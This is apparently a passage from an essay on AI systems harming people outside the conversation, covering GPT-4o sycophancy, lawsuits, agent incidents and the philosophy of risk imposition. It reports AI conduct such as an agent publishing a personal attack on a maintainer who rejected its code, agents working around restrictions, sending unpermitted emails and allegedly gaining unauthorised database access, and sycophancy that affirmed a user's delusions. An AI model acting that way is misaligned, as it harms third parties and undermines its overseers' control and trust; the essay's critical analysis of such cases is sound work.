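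OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour or personality problems, even if user tests looked good. It also considered an early testing phase for volunteer users. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

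These changes probably help third parties somewhat, since a user may come to regret a message sent in anger. But long-term satisfaction still measures only how the user feels. If someone cuts off a sister on a chatbot's advice and remains pleased about it for years, the advice counts as a success. Volunteers who test early versions are also users, so their feedback has the same limitation. A sycophancy test can do better if it includes disputes in which the user is in the wrong, because it can then give a lower score to a reply that ignores the other person, even if the user loved it.

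It is unclear how much the thumbs-up data contributed to the problem. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and its account describes no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, partly to reduce sycophancy. Some users then complained that the new model had lost too much of its personality, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring some of it back (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). Pressure from users clearly continued after the April update. The 51% figure comes from models of the GPT-4o generation, so it is weak evidence of how often the assistants of late 2026 flatter people.

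### The death of Suzanne Adams

Collins and colleagues' article is mainly about the killing of Suzanne Adams, 83. Police say her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed her and then himself in August 2025 at the home they shared in Connecticut. In December her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. Collins and colleagues describe the suit as the first wrongful-death case to tie a chatbot to a homicide rather than a suicide. The estate calls Adams "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT".

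Soelberg had publicly posted hours of videos of his conversations, in which ChatGPT assured him that he wasn't mentally ill and affirmed his suspicion that people were conspiring against him. Collins and colleagues report that ChatGPT also endorsed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him.

Other claims come from the estate alone. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to trust nobody but the chatbot, never suggested that he see a mental health professional, and turned him against his mother over months of conversation. It also alleges that OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to be sycophantic and compressed months of safety testing into a week. The public chats contain no specific discussion of killing Adams. The estate says that OpenAI has declined to hand over the full chat history.

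In OpenAI's first response, a spokesperson called the situation heartbreaking and said the company would review the filings, but did not address the merits. The company also said it was improving ChatGPT's training to recognise distress and calm conversations down, and that it now routed sensitive conversations to safer models. These measures are all aimed at the user, so they could have protected Adams only by helping her son.

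As of the latest reports, no court had tested the allegations. A San Francisco judge has combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI so they can be handled together, including the one over Adams's death, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The son's estate has filed a separate federal suit, which OpenAI asked a judge in March 2026 to dismiss as largely a copy of the mother's case, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*.

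Even if the Adams estate proves everything it alleges, a single case can show only that a chatbot's agreement with a user can lead to a third party's death. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would need to know how many users hold delusions about someone close to them, and how many of those users would have become violent without a chatbot. The estate also alleges that OpenAI made GPT-4o sycophantic on purpose, but the public conversations can't establish that preference training was responsible, because they don't show which part of the model's training produced a given reply.

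### Agents that deal with strangers

A chatbot that gives advice affects other people through its user, who can still decide not to act on it. A software agent can carry out tasks by itself, such as writing and sending emails, making bookings and buying things. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that OpenAI was rolling out a system of agents called Dots in ChatGPT by October 2026.

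Agents can cause harm that is tiny for each person but large in total. Suppose a user wants a plumber, and the agent emails 200 firms. If each email takes 30 seconds to read, the agent uses 100 minutes of other people's time to save its user perhaps 20 minutes of searching. The user sees one good quote and presses thumbs-up. None of the other 199 firms would bother to complain about half a minute, even if they knew whom to complain to.

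Volunteers who maintain free software already face this problem. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a charting tool downloaded about 130 million times a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes a post in which he describes a surge of poor contributions from people using coding agents, which strains the volunteers who review them. The project therefore required every contribution to involve a human who understood the changes.

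In February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted some code, and Shambaugh rejected it under that rule. The agent responded by writing and publishing an angry attack that accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy, and it later apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*. Shambaugh was neither the agent's operator nor its user. The harm was reputational rather than physical, but it fell on a named person who had only enforced a project's rules.

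It is unclear whether anyone told the agent to publish the attack. In a later post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh uses activity records to show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. He considers this good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The records make it unlikely that a person was typing every step, but someone could still have ordered the attack and left the agent to carry it out.

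The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026). The operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. According to a copy of the post on Longterm Wiki, the operator had switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

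There is no good evidence that preference training caused the attack. Since the operator kept changing models, outsiders can't easily tell whose training to examine. If users' approval trained a model to get tasks done, it might come to treat a refusal as an obstacle. But the operator's instructions could also explain the attack, and so could the many angry posts by rejected contributors in the internet text that models are trained on. The incident does show that these models' training did not reliably stop one from publishing a personal attack on a stranger.

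In another incident, on 18 July 2026, the developer Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. The police learned of it from Anthropic in October and pointed out that such cases involve grieving families.

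Anthropic attributed most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given, and said it was changing its training in response. Training therefore seems to be part of the problem, but not necessarily training on human preferences. Developers also reward agents automatically for completing tasks, and agents could learn persistence from those rewards without any rater having approved of it. No user was waiting for the Philadelphia tip, so user approval can't have prompted it that day.

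A lawsuit from November 2026 alleges more incidents of this kind. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups claim, citing press reports, that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library and gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. If an agent gets into a health database, the patients in it are third parties who are much less likely than Shambaugh to find out. Better-isolated test environments would probably protect them more than better raters would.

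NDTV reports that in tests Anthropic published in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without permission while pursuing a goal. The report doesn't identify anyone who was harmed, but a user who rates only the finished task may never learn that the agent emailed someone in the user's name.

### Developers' written rules

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules for how their models should behave both mention people outside the conversation. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude distinguishes Claude's "principals" (Anthropic, the operator and the user) from everyone else. Claude acts on behalf of its principals but should still care about other people's wellbeing. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. It should also weigh possible harm to third parties against the benefits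 of helping.

The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec aims to prevent serious harm to users and others, and it protects the privacy of people users ask about. It also tells models not to be sycophantic, mostly for the user's good.

The Model Spec and the constitution would probably lead to the same reply in an extreme case such as Soelberg's. They differ more in the case of the quarrelling sisters. A missing apology hardly counts as serious harm, so under the Model Spec the absent sister is protected mainly by the rule against flattery, which exists for the benefit of the sister using the chatbot. The constitution gives Claude a direct reason to consider the absent sister, but Claude has only the other sister's account from which to guess what she would want.

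A rule protects third parties only if training makes the model follow it. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025. The company still released a sycophantic model because no release test checked for it. The figures from Cheng and colleagues are in effect an outside test of the same behaviour, and the models of that generation did badly.

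In simulations by researchers working with Anthropic, frontier AI agents helped users commit fraud, whose victims are usually outside the conversation. The researchers designed the scenarios to be high-stakes, so the results show that a model can fail to protect outsiders but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

A developer could test fairness to absent people more directly by giving the model the same dispute twice, once as told by each side. If the model tells both sisters that they were entirely in the right, it has been unfair to at least one of them. If a model affirmed each side 80% of the time and its two verdicts were independent, it would affirm both sides in 64% of disputes. The test doesn't require anyone to decide who was right, and the real sister doesn't have to take part.

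### What protecting others costs users

A chatbot that protected third parties in the simplest way, by refusing to discuss them, would be useless for most personal advice, because personal problems nearly always involve somebody else. It would also fail users who are victims themselves, such as a teenager describing a violent parent. The parent is a third party, but reminding the teenager to consider the parent's feelings would be especially unhelpful.

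When few users are dangerous, even an accurate system for reporting them can flag mostly harmless people. Suppose that 10 million people complain to a chatbot about someone close to them, and that 100 of them will become violent. A detector that catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, so more than 99.9% of those flagged would be harmless. If the company passed every name to the police, officers would have to find the 90 real threats on that list, and they would question many people who had said something foolish in private.

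Under both companies' written rules, models should not report users to outside authorities on their own initiative. The Philadelphia tip suggests why this is sensible for now. It was false, and it caused little trouble only because it was marked as spam. A convincing false report about a real person could do much more damage, and that person might well be another third party.

Human reviewers could filter out some of the mistakes, but they would have to read people's conversations. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The people those users write about also have privacy at stake. If a user writes about a sister's drinking, the reviewer learns about it, even though the sister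 never agreed to any terms of service. Closer monitoring may therefore protect third parties from violence while exposing their secrets to more people.

People who were hurt, or whose relatives were, are now asking courts to make developers do more. After the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The widow of a man killed in the shooting says that ChatGPT helped to plan it and argues that the right to free speech doesn't protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Legal liability is a separate question, but the calculation above gives OpenAI's point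 about foresight some support where the only sign is an angry conversation. It gives much less where a user has described a plan, since far fewer harmless people do that.

Warnings from the person at risk can be more informative than anything in the chat. On 9 April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before, when it first learned of the situation. A judge then ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

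In this case somebody outside the conversation gave feedback that changed what the system did. She could do so only because she knew that ChatGPT was involved. According to her estate, Suzanne Adams did not know that ChatGPT was telling her son she was a threat. A complaints channel for non-users would also attract false complaints, including from stalkers who want to cut their victims off from help. A temporary lock with a hearing a few weeks later limits that damage, but few disputes are serious enough to go before a judge.

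When a user describes an ordinary quarrel, the chatbot can help them and also ask how the other person might describe what happened. This burdens the user much less than a refusal or a report would, because they keep their privacy and still get an answer, though they may like it slightly less. If the developer trains on thumbs-up data, that small loss of approval is enough to discourage the question, so the developer has to reward the question separately.

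## When it is permissible to expose others to risk

Delivery robots, driverless cars and chatbots all endanger people who never agreed to it. That can't be enough to make using them wrong, because almost everything people do exposes somebody to some risk. Driving to a café might kill a pedestrian. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, points out that even going to sleep carries a tiny risk for others, because a telemarketer whose call goes unanswered might go home early and die in a lightning strike. A right against all exposure to risk would forbid nearly every act, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of paralysis. An account of permissible risk has to avoid this problem without leaving people free to endanger each other as they please.

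### The robot town

Suppose a company's delivery robots serve 20,000 customers in a town. Another 100,000 people use the pavements but never order anything, and each of them has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of being seriously injured by a robot. The expected number of serious injuries among these non-customers is 0.1 a year, or one every ten years on average.

Suppose the service is worth $10 a year to each customer and a serious injury is as bad as losing $500,000. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) uses the same sum as full compensation for a severe injury in an example about debris falling from aircraft. Each pedestrian's risk then amounts to an expected loss of 50 cents a year. Pricing a broken spine is crude, but it helps show where the accounts disagree.

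### Expected benefit

One answer is to choose the action with the greatest total expected benefit, counting everyone. American federal agencies have long regulated in roughly this way. Morgan-Knapp notes that President Reagan ordered them in 1981 to maximise net benefits to society, and that the order was reaffirmed under Presidents Clinton and Obama. This approach would not forbid ordinary acts that carry some risk to others, such as going to sleep, because they do far more good than harm.

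In the robot town, customers gain $200,000 a year and pedestrians lose $50,000, so the company may run its robots. It could do so even if each customer gained only $2.51. The same comparison determines how careful the company must be. Halving the risk with a lower speed limit would save pedestrians $25,000 a year, so the company should slow its robots only if this costs customers less than $1.25 each.

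The total doesn't depend on who gains and who loses, so it would be the same if the customers and the pedestrians were the same people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives an example. Exposing one person to a 90% chance of death means 0.9 expected deaths, while exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each means one expected death. A planner who maximises expected benefit must expose the single person. In the robot town, the company might reduce expected injuries from 0.1 to 0.09 a year by sending every robot past a garage where one attendant works. Maximising expected benefit would mean choosing the new route, although the attendant would then have a 9% chance of serious injury every year.

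A defender of expected-benefit reasoning can add fairness to the objective, much as Geisslinger and colleagues' driving planner adds a penalty for unequal risk. A large enough penalty would save the attendant, but we can't work out from the total how large it should be. Without such a penalty, the reasoning implies that the company should run the robots, pay for safety only where it is good value, and give pedestrians nothing.

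### Rights with a threshold

A right against being exposed to risk can protect the attendant directly. To avoid forbidding almost all action, the right could apply only above some level of risk, say five in a million per year. The robot town would then be acceptable, but the route past the garage would violate the attendant's right no matter how many injuries it prevented elsewhere.

The threshold is hard to justify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Nozick observed that rights traditionally have no minimum size. Stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If the robot company took 50 cents from every pedestrian's pocket each year, nobody would accept the small amount as an excuse, so it is unclear why the company may impose a risk valued at 50 cents on each of them.

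It is also hard to decide what the threshold should apply to. A pedestrian who passes 300 robots a year faces a risk of about three in a billion each time. A limit on the risk from each encounter would never stop the company, even if the company doubled its fleet every year. With a limit on the total risk from all robots, if each company adds one in a million, the first five can operate freely, but the sixth violates everyone's rights even though it does the same thing as the first.

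In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) considers another strategy, which lets people infringe the right but requires them to pay compensation whenever they do. Holm finds serious practical problems with both strategies and concludes that, without a good account of the threshold, paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, defends a right against having risk imposed on us by rethinking risk. Risk can depend on how abnormal things would have to be for a harm to happen, as well as on how probable the harm is. This seems promising for robots. Suppose one robot would injure a pedestrian only if three unrelated parts failed at once, while another routinely squeezes past people. An injury from the first would be very abnormal, but an injury from the second would need no special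 explanation. Even if the two injuries were equally probable, the pedestrian seems to have a stronger complaint about the second robot. However, normalcy would still need a cut-off, and frequent close passes can come to seem normal once a town gets used to them.

The most common reply is that the right is only prima facie, meaning that a good enough reason can override it. This avoids paralysis but leaves open which reasons are good enough, called the exemption problem in the encyclopedia. For the robot company, a rights account with a threshold sets a maximum risk for each person and requires no further care below it. Nobody has shown why the maximum should be five in a million rather than one in two million, a limit that would ban the robots.

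### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson bases his answer to the exemption problem on the fact that people endanger each other. If Ann may expose Ben to a risk by driving, Ben may do the same to her. Most exchanges are less direct, as when somebody who never drives still depends on ambulances and on the lorries that stock the shops. Hansson therefore proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

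Morgan-Knapp quotes a longer version from 2013, which adds three conditions. The practice must be persistently aimed at justice, the exposed person must accept the practice by using its advantages, and that person must have as much influence over the exposure as everyone in the same position can have without losing the benefits.

Whether the robots pass depends on how broadly we define the system. If it includes only delivery robots, pedestrians lose 50 cents a year and get nothing back. Hansson thinks that judging risks so narrowly would paralyse industry, because every product has some people who have no use for it. Judging all of society as one system would be impractical, since a pavement regulator can't audit hospitals and airlines. Hansson settles on whole sectors, such as transport. Most pedestrians gain far more than 50 cents a year from transport, so the robots would pass.

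Morgan-Knapp objects that nothing seems to justify choosing sectors in particular, and that even sectors have losers. The Amish, a religious community whose members travel by horse and buggy, face danger from cars but refuse to use them. A pedestrian who does benefit from transport also has reason to worry. If buses and lorries are worth $500 a year to her, a robot company could impose a risk equivalent to a $50 loss and she would still have a large net benefit. She might reasonably ask why the benefit she gets from buses and lorries should justify the risk from robots.

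Hansson's condition about influence is part of a reply. If pedestrians could have robots drive more slowly without losing the benefits that justify the risk, they should have that choice. According to the encyclopedia, such a system can also be required to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. A wheelchair user who gains little from transport, and whose route the robots block, would then have a claim to clear kerbs. In the robot town, the company may operate if pedestrians get a real say over speeds and routes and somebody checks on the people who gain least. The company must do more under Hansson's account than under a threshold, but the account doesn't show that the robots themselves must benefit the pedestrians.

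### Justifying the risk to each person

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer sets out two constraints on what counts as reasonable. First, people may object only on their own behalf, so a million small complaints never add up to a large one. Second, people cannot reasonably reject a principle because it burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

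*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells an example from Scanlon that shows the appeal of comparing individual complaints. Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. No single viewer's complaint compares with Jones's, however many millions are watching, so the broadcast has to stop.

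Contractualists disagree about how to treat a harm that may never happen. Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so they multiply each harm by its probability. Ex post contractualists compare the harms people could foreseeably suffer and count those harms in full.

Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, illustrates the difference with a case by the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they all receive the same vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying.

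Suppose a million children can be given one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 would leave every child with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 would give each child a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, so about a thousand would die. An ex post contractualist compares one child's death with another child's paralysed leg and seems forced to choose vaccine 1. An ex ante contractualist asks what each child could object to beforehand. Every child has reason to want vaccine 2, since that risk is better than the certain paralysis of a leg. Most people think vaccine 2 is the right choice, and this case is the usual argument for the ex ante view.

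### When only the customers gain

Frick's case is so convincing because every child's prospects improve. In the robot town, pedestrians bear risk without sharing the customers' benefits, so nobody can tell a pedestrian that the risk was a good bet for her.

Ex ante contractualists can respond in two ways. As Endörfer describes the view, we compare the largest individual burdens. A ban would cost a customer $10 a year, while the robots cost a pedestrian 50 cents, so the pedestrian can't reasonably reject them. Morgan-Knapp's stricter test permits a risky activity only if its expected value is not negative for anyone. Under this test, the robots must stay off the pavement until the pedestrians at least break even.

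Two changes to the town example show how the two tests also differ from expected-benefit reasoning. In the first, the service is worth only $1 a year to each customer. In the second, the risk falls only on 1,000 people who walk with sticks, each of whom has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury. The expected number of injuries is still 0.1 a year, but each person at risk now has an expected loss of $50.

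| Town | Greatest total benefit | Largest individual burden | No expected losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service worth $10, risk spread evenly | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed only if pedestrians get 50 cents' worth of benefit |
| Service worth $1, risk spread evenly | Banned | Allowed | Banned, since customers gain too little to make up the loss |
| Service worth $10, risk concentrated on 1,000 people | Allowed | Banned | Allowed only if those people get $50 worth of benefit |

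The second row is awkward for contractualists. Their theory is meant to protect individuals from the pursuit of total benefit, but here comparing individual burdens protects pedestrians less than adding up all the gains and losses would. The total loss is $50,000 and the total gain only $20,000, yet the robots pass the contractualist test because the loss is spread over five times as many people as the gain. Systems that save a few people a little trouble while slightly endangering a crowd will often fit this pattern.

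Frick has noticed a similar problem. Suikkanen describes a case in which a mine's owners can either rescue Gareth, a trapped miner, or spend the money on safety and cut the other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%. If there are a million other miners, the safety measures would save 20,000 lives. An ex ante contractualist must still rescue Gareth, because his near-certain death outweighs a two-percentage-point reduction in any other miner's risk. Frick concludes that justifiability to each person is only part of what makes an act right, and that other people's welfare matters too. With that addition, a contractualist can ban the $1 robots, but has to bring back some of the adding up of welfare across people that contractualism was supposed to replace.

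The third row matters most in practice. Even if the average risk is one in a million, the risk may be much greater for people who walk slowly or whom the robot's sensors detect poorly. A company that publishes only the average hasn't shown that the risk is small for any particular person.

### What would make pedestrians better off

Morgan-Knapp suggests two ways to help people who would otherwise be expected losers. Regulators can require safety measures beyond what cost-benefit analysis would recommend, because the customers' savings don't count as a benefit to the pedestrian. But some risk always remains, so safety measures alone still leave someone who gains nothing from the robots with an expected loss. Regulators must then also direct some of the benefits to the people at risk.

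In the robot town, giving each pedestrian 50 cents' worth of benefit would cost $50,000 a year, or $2.50 per customer. If customers order once a week, a charge of five cents per delivery would more than cover it. The money could pay for smoother pavements, provided that the people exposed to the robots are the ones who use those pavements.

Robots might also benefit pedestrians without any payment. Suppose the same lunches would otherwise arrive by van, and the vans would expose each pedestrian to a risk of three in a million. Replacing them with robots lowers that risk to one in a million, an improvement worth $1 a year. Everyone can now expect to benefit, so the usual ex ante defence applies again.

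That argument depends on the baseline, meaning the situation we compare the robots with. An operator will prefer to compare them with vans, while a pedestrian in a street that used to have few deliveries may prefer to compare them with an empty pavement. Even if vans are the right baseline, being safer than a van isn't enough to make a robot permissible. Endörfer quotes the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's point that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at a lower one. They could therefore reject a robot that is safer than a van if the company could make it safer still at little expense.

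Redirecting benefits also has the uncomfortable consequence of making it cheaper for companies to operate in poor neighbourhoods, because an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Morgan-Knapp acknowledges this but replies that residents there are not expected to end up worse off and will often do better. This is a fair reply about each project on its own, but a town might still dislike sending all its robots through the same few streets.

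### Known and unknown victims

Ex ante contractualism faces a different challenge in cases where somebody is certain to suffer. In an example by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, which Suikkanen discusses, a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. You can remove it, but you will catch pneumonia if you do. The explosion would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Each labourer has a 1% chance of hitting the mine, so each one's expected burden is a tenth as bad as yours, and an ex ante contractualist must allow you to leave the mine there.

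Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is a mistake, because one of the labourers will hit the mine, and not knowing which one is no reason to discount that person's complaint. Frick replies with the example of Clara, a child who chooses between the two vaccines for herself. It would make sense for her to take vaccine 2, and if it failed, she couldn't complain about the choice. Frick thinks it would be odd if a child facing the same odds in a crowd had a stronger complaint just because someone else would have died if that child had been lucky. This is a good reply about vaccines, but it is weaker for robots because the pedestrian, unlike Clara, has nothing to gain from the risk.

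Steuwer's position falls between these two and depends on whether the victim is already fixed. In one example, a dust cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, but that person is already certain to die, so Steuwer counts their complaint in full. In another, a giant roulette wheel drops a ball that kills a random Californian. Before the wheel spins, no particular person is certain to die, so Steuwer discounts each resident's complaint to reflect a one in 40 million chance of death.

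Robots can create either kind of victim. Suppose that the sensors can't detect one unusual type of walking frame and that a single resident uses it on the robots' route every day. The company may know only that one person in 100,000 is in danger, but that person is almost sure to be hit sooner or later. On Steuwer's view, the company can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know who the person was. If an injury depends instead on who happens to be passing when a brake fails, everyone's complaint is small. (Many street accidents are hard to place. They look like chance to an engineer, though a physicist with enough information might have predicted the victim.)

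Another problem with judging rules by people's prospects beforehand is that it could justify letting doctors pick a few people at random for painful, involuntary experiments, since the resulting medical advances might improve everyone's prospects. Frick responds with a "decomposition test", which requires every voluntary step in carrying out a rule to be justifiable to each person at the time. The rule allowing experiments fails this test because the doctors can't justify taking hold of an unwilling patient to that patient.

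Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, considers a principle that separates such cases differently, according to which aims an action is in principle consistent with. Running delivery robots is consistent with the aim of hurting nobody, since the deliveries would go just as well if no one got hurt. The experiments aren't consistent with that aim, because they can't proceed without hurting their subjects.

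Under Frick's test, a good average safety record doesn't justify what a robot does once it has detected a particular person in danger. If a robot is about to hit a pedestrian, the company can't justify driving on by pointing out that the pedestrian's risk was tiny that morning. Ex ante contractualism therefore requires the robot to brake for people it detects in danger, and requires the company to look for people whose risk is far above average. Whether the company also owes something to pedestrians at ordinary risk depends on which of the two ex ante tests is right. Morgan-Knapp's seems closer to the spirit of contractualism, because it gives each pedestrian a reason to accept the robots that doesn't appeal to someone else's benefit. Yet paying everyone 50 cents would satisfy it even if the one person a robot maimed got nothing more, which Endörfer calls callous.

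### Comparing the harms people end up with

An ex post contractualist can explain why that would be callous. After the injury, one person has a broken spine. If the town had banned the robots, no one would have lost more than a convenient lunch. The injured person's complaint is plainly greater, so the robots seem impermissible no matter how many customers they serve or how much profit they make.

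This applies only if the injury is foreseeable. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when one is expected, which happens when each of $n$ people faces a probability of about $1/n$. In the robot town, that takes ten years:

| Period or area | Expected injuries | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One town, one year | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| One town, ten years | 1 | 63% |
| One town, fifty years | 5 | 99.3% |
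| A hundred towns, one year | 10 | Over 99.9% |

Endörfer also describes the threshold as the point where at least one injury is nearly certain, but the probability of at least one injury is only 63% when the expected number is one. If the threshold applied to each town's annual permit, no injury would ever count as foreseeable, even though a company operating in a hundred towns would injure about ten people a year. Contractualists assess general principles rather than single acts, so it seems more appropriate to apply the threshold to the longer periods and larger areas.

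The usual objection to judging risks ex post is that it would again rule out ordinary activities. Flying, driving and building bridges all foreseeably kill someone, and hardly any one person's benefit from them is as large as the loss to someone who dies. Some contractualists think the ex post view can still be defended. Holm (2018), in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, argues that it remains viable. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, argues that contractualists should judge risks ex post because the consequences of the ex ante view are too hard for them to accept.

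Suikkanen's proposed fix is to let people object both to the harm they suffered and to the risk they faced. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith, Smith can complain about the risk even if the gun doesn't fire. If it does fire, Smith can also complain about the harm, and the two complaints add up because they belong to the same person. In the vaccine case, a child given vaccine 1 can object to a paralysed leg and to having faced certain paralysis. A child who dies after vaccine 2 can object to dying and to having faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of it. If risks weigh heavily enough, the first child's combined complaint is stronger, so vaccine 2 is the right choice.

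Suikkanen's addition strengthens the pedestrian's case against the robot company, because an injured pedestrian can object to both the injury and the risk, while a customer in a town without robots suffers no injury and faces no added risk. The addition would help the company if the alternative to robots were vans, because a pedestrian hit by a van could complain of an equally bad injury and a risk three times as great. Suikkanen suggests something similar for aviation, which also saves lives.

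The repair is also very flexible. Suikkanen argues that some version of it will match whatever verdicts turn out to be right, because one can decide how strongly risks count. That protects the theory from counterexamples, but it also means a town can't use the theory to work out how much weight to give risks.

Steuwer raises a problem that matters for machines that all run the same software. In the robot town, injuries happen independently, and there is a 9.5% chance each year that somebody gets hurt. Suppose instead that the robots are perfectly safe except for a one in a million chance each year that a faulty update makes the fleet injure all 100,000 pedestrians at once. Each person's risk and the expected number of injuries are the same. But if an ex post contractualist discounts the worst-off person's complaint by the probability that anyone gets hurt, the complaint falls from about $48,000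 to 50 cents, and the faulty update would be much easier to justify than the scattered accidents.

That seems wrong, and many people would judge the mass injury worse. Steuwer argues that an ex post contractualist can avoid such results only by adding up the small complaints, which would also allow the football fans' complaints to outweigh Jones's. Counting the fans' annoyance as a different kind of complaint from a risk of death might help, but an ex ante contractualist could draw the same distinction.

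The ex post view, applied strictly, bans the robots in the original town. Endörfer thinks it can permit them if the injured person receives enough compensation afterwards to make the remaining burden small.

### Power over other people's safety

All of these accounts look at how much risk people face and what they get in return. Some people also object that nobody asked them before exposing them to risk. In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of Google's self-driving cars and throwing rocks at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a couple's 10-year-old son. The father said he didn't want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and his wife complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test."

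Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* that such residents have a complaint even if nobody gets hurt. They draw on republican political philosophy, in which freedom means not living at someone else's mercy. An enslaved person whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind.

On Maheshwari and Nyholm's account, imposing a risk on people can wrong them by dominating them. This happens when the party imposing the risk has power that those people can't control. Such a party can use its power at will, without facing a significant penalty or having to justify itself. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the Arizona tests fit this description. They write that companies moved testing there from states with stricter rules, and that no procedure required anyone to consult the residents.

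Two towns with the same injury figures can therefore differ. In one, the company sets the robots' speed and routes as it likes and can change both overnight with a software update. In the other, the company needs approval from a council that includes pedestrians and can withdraw its permit. Even if the company in the first town has been careful so far, pedestrians there have to trust it to stay careful.

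It is less clear whether good outcomes can answer this complaint. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that the father in Chandler might eventually benefit from self-driving cars, but that this wouldn't outweigh his objection. Their view has some force, because even if replacing vans with robots makes everyone safer, the company can still raise the speed limit tomorrow. Payment doesn't solve this either, since a person can receive 50 cents a year and have no more control than before.

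However, Maheshwari and Nyholm do let benefits count elsewhere. Critics may object that their account would condemn ordinary life and bring back paralysis, since even someone playing frisbee in a park exposes strangers to a small risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination is only one reason against imposing a risk, and that the benefits of frisbee and driving often outweigh it. They then need to explain why much larger benefits couldn't outweigh domination in Chandler.

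Their own account suggests a better reply, because it treats domination as a matter of degree. Somebody in the park can move away from the frisbee or throw one too. A pedestrian can't easily avoid every pavement and has no way to put the robot company at risk in return, so the company has much more power over the pedestrian than the frisbee player has over a stranger. Large benefits don't justify leaving all the decisions to the company, but they can make it right to allow robots while the town works out how to control them. If a fleet would halve serious injuries, for example, delaying it for years to design the perfect council would be a poor way of respecting pedestrians.

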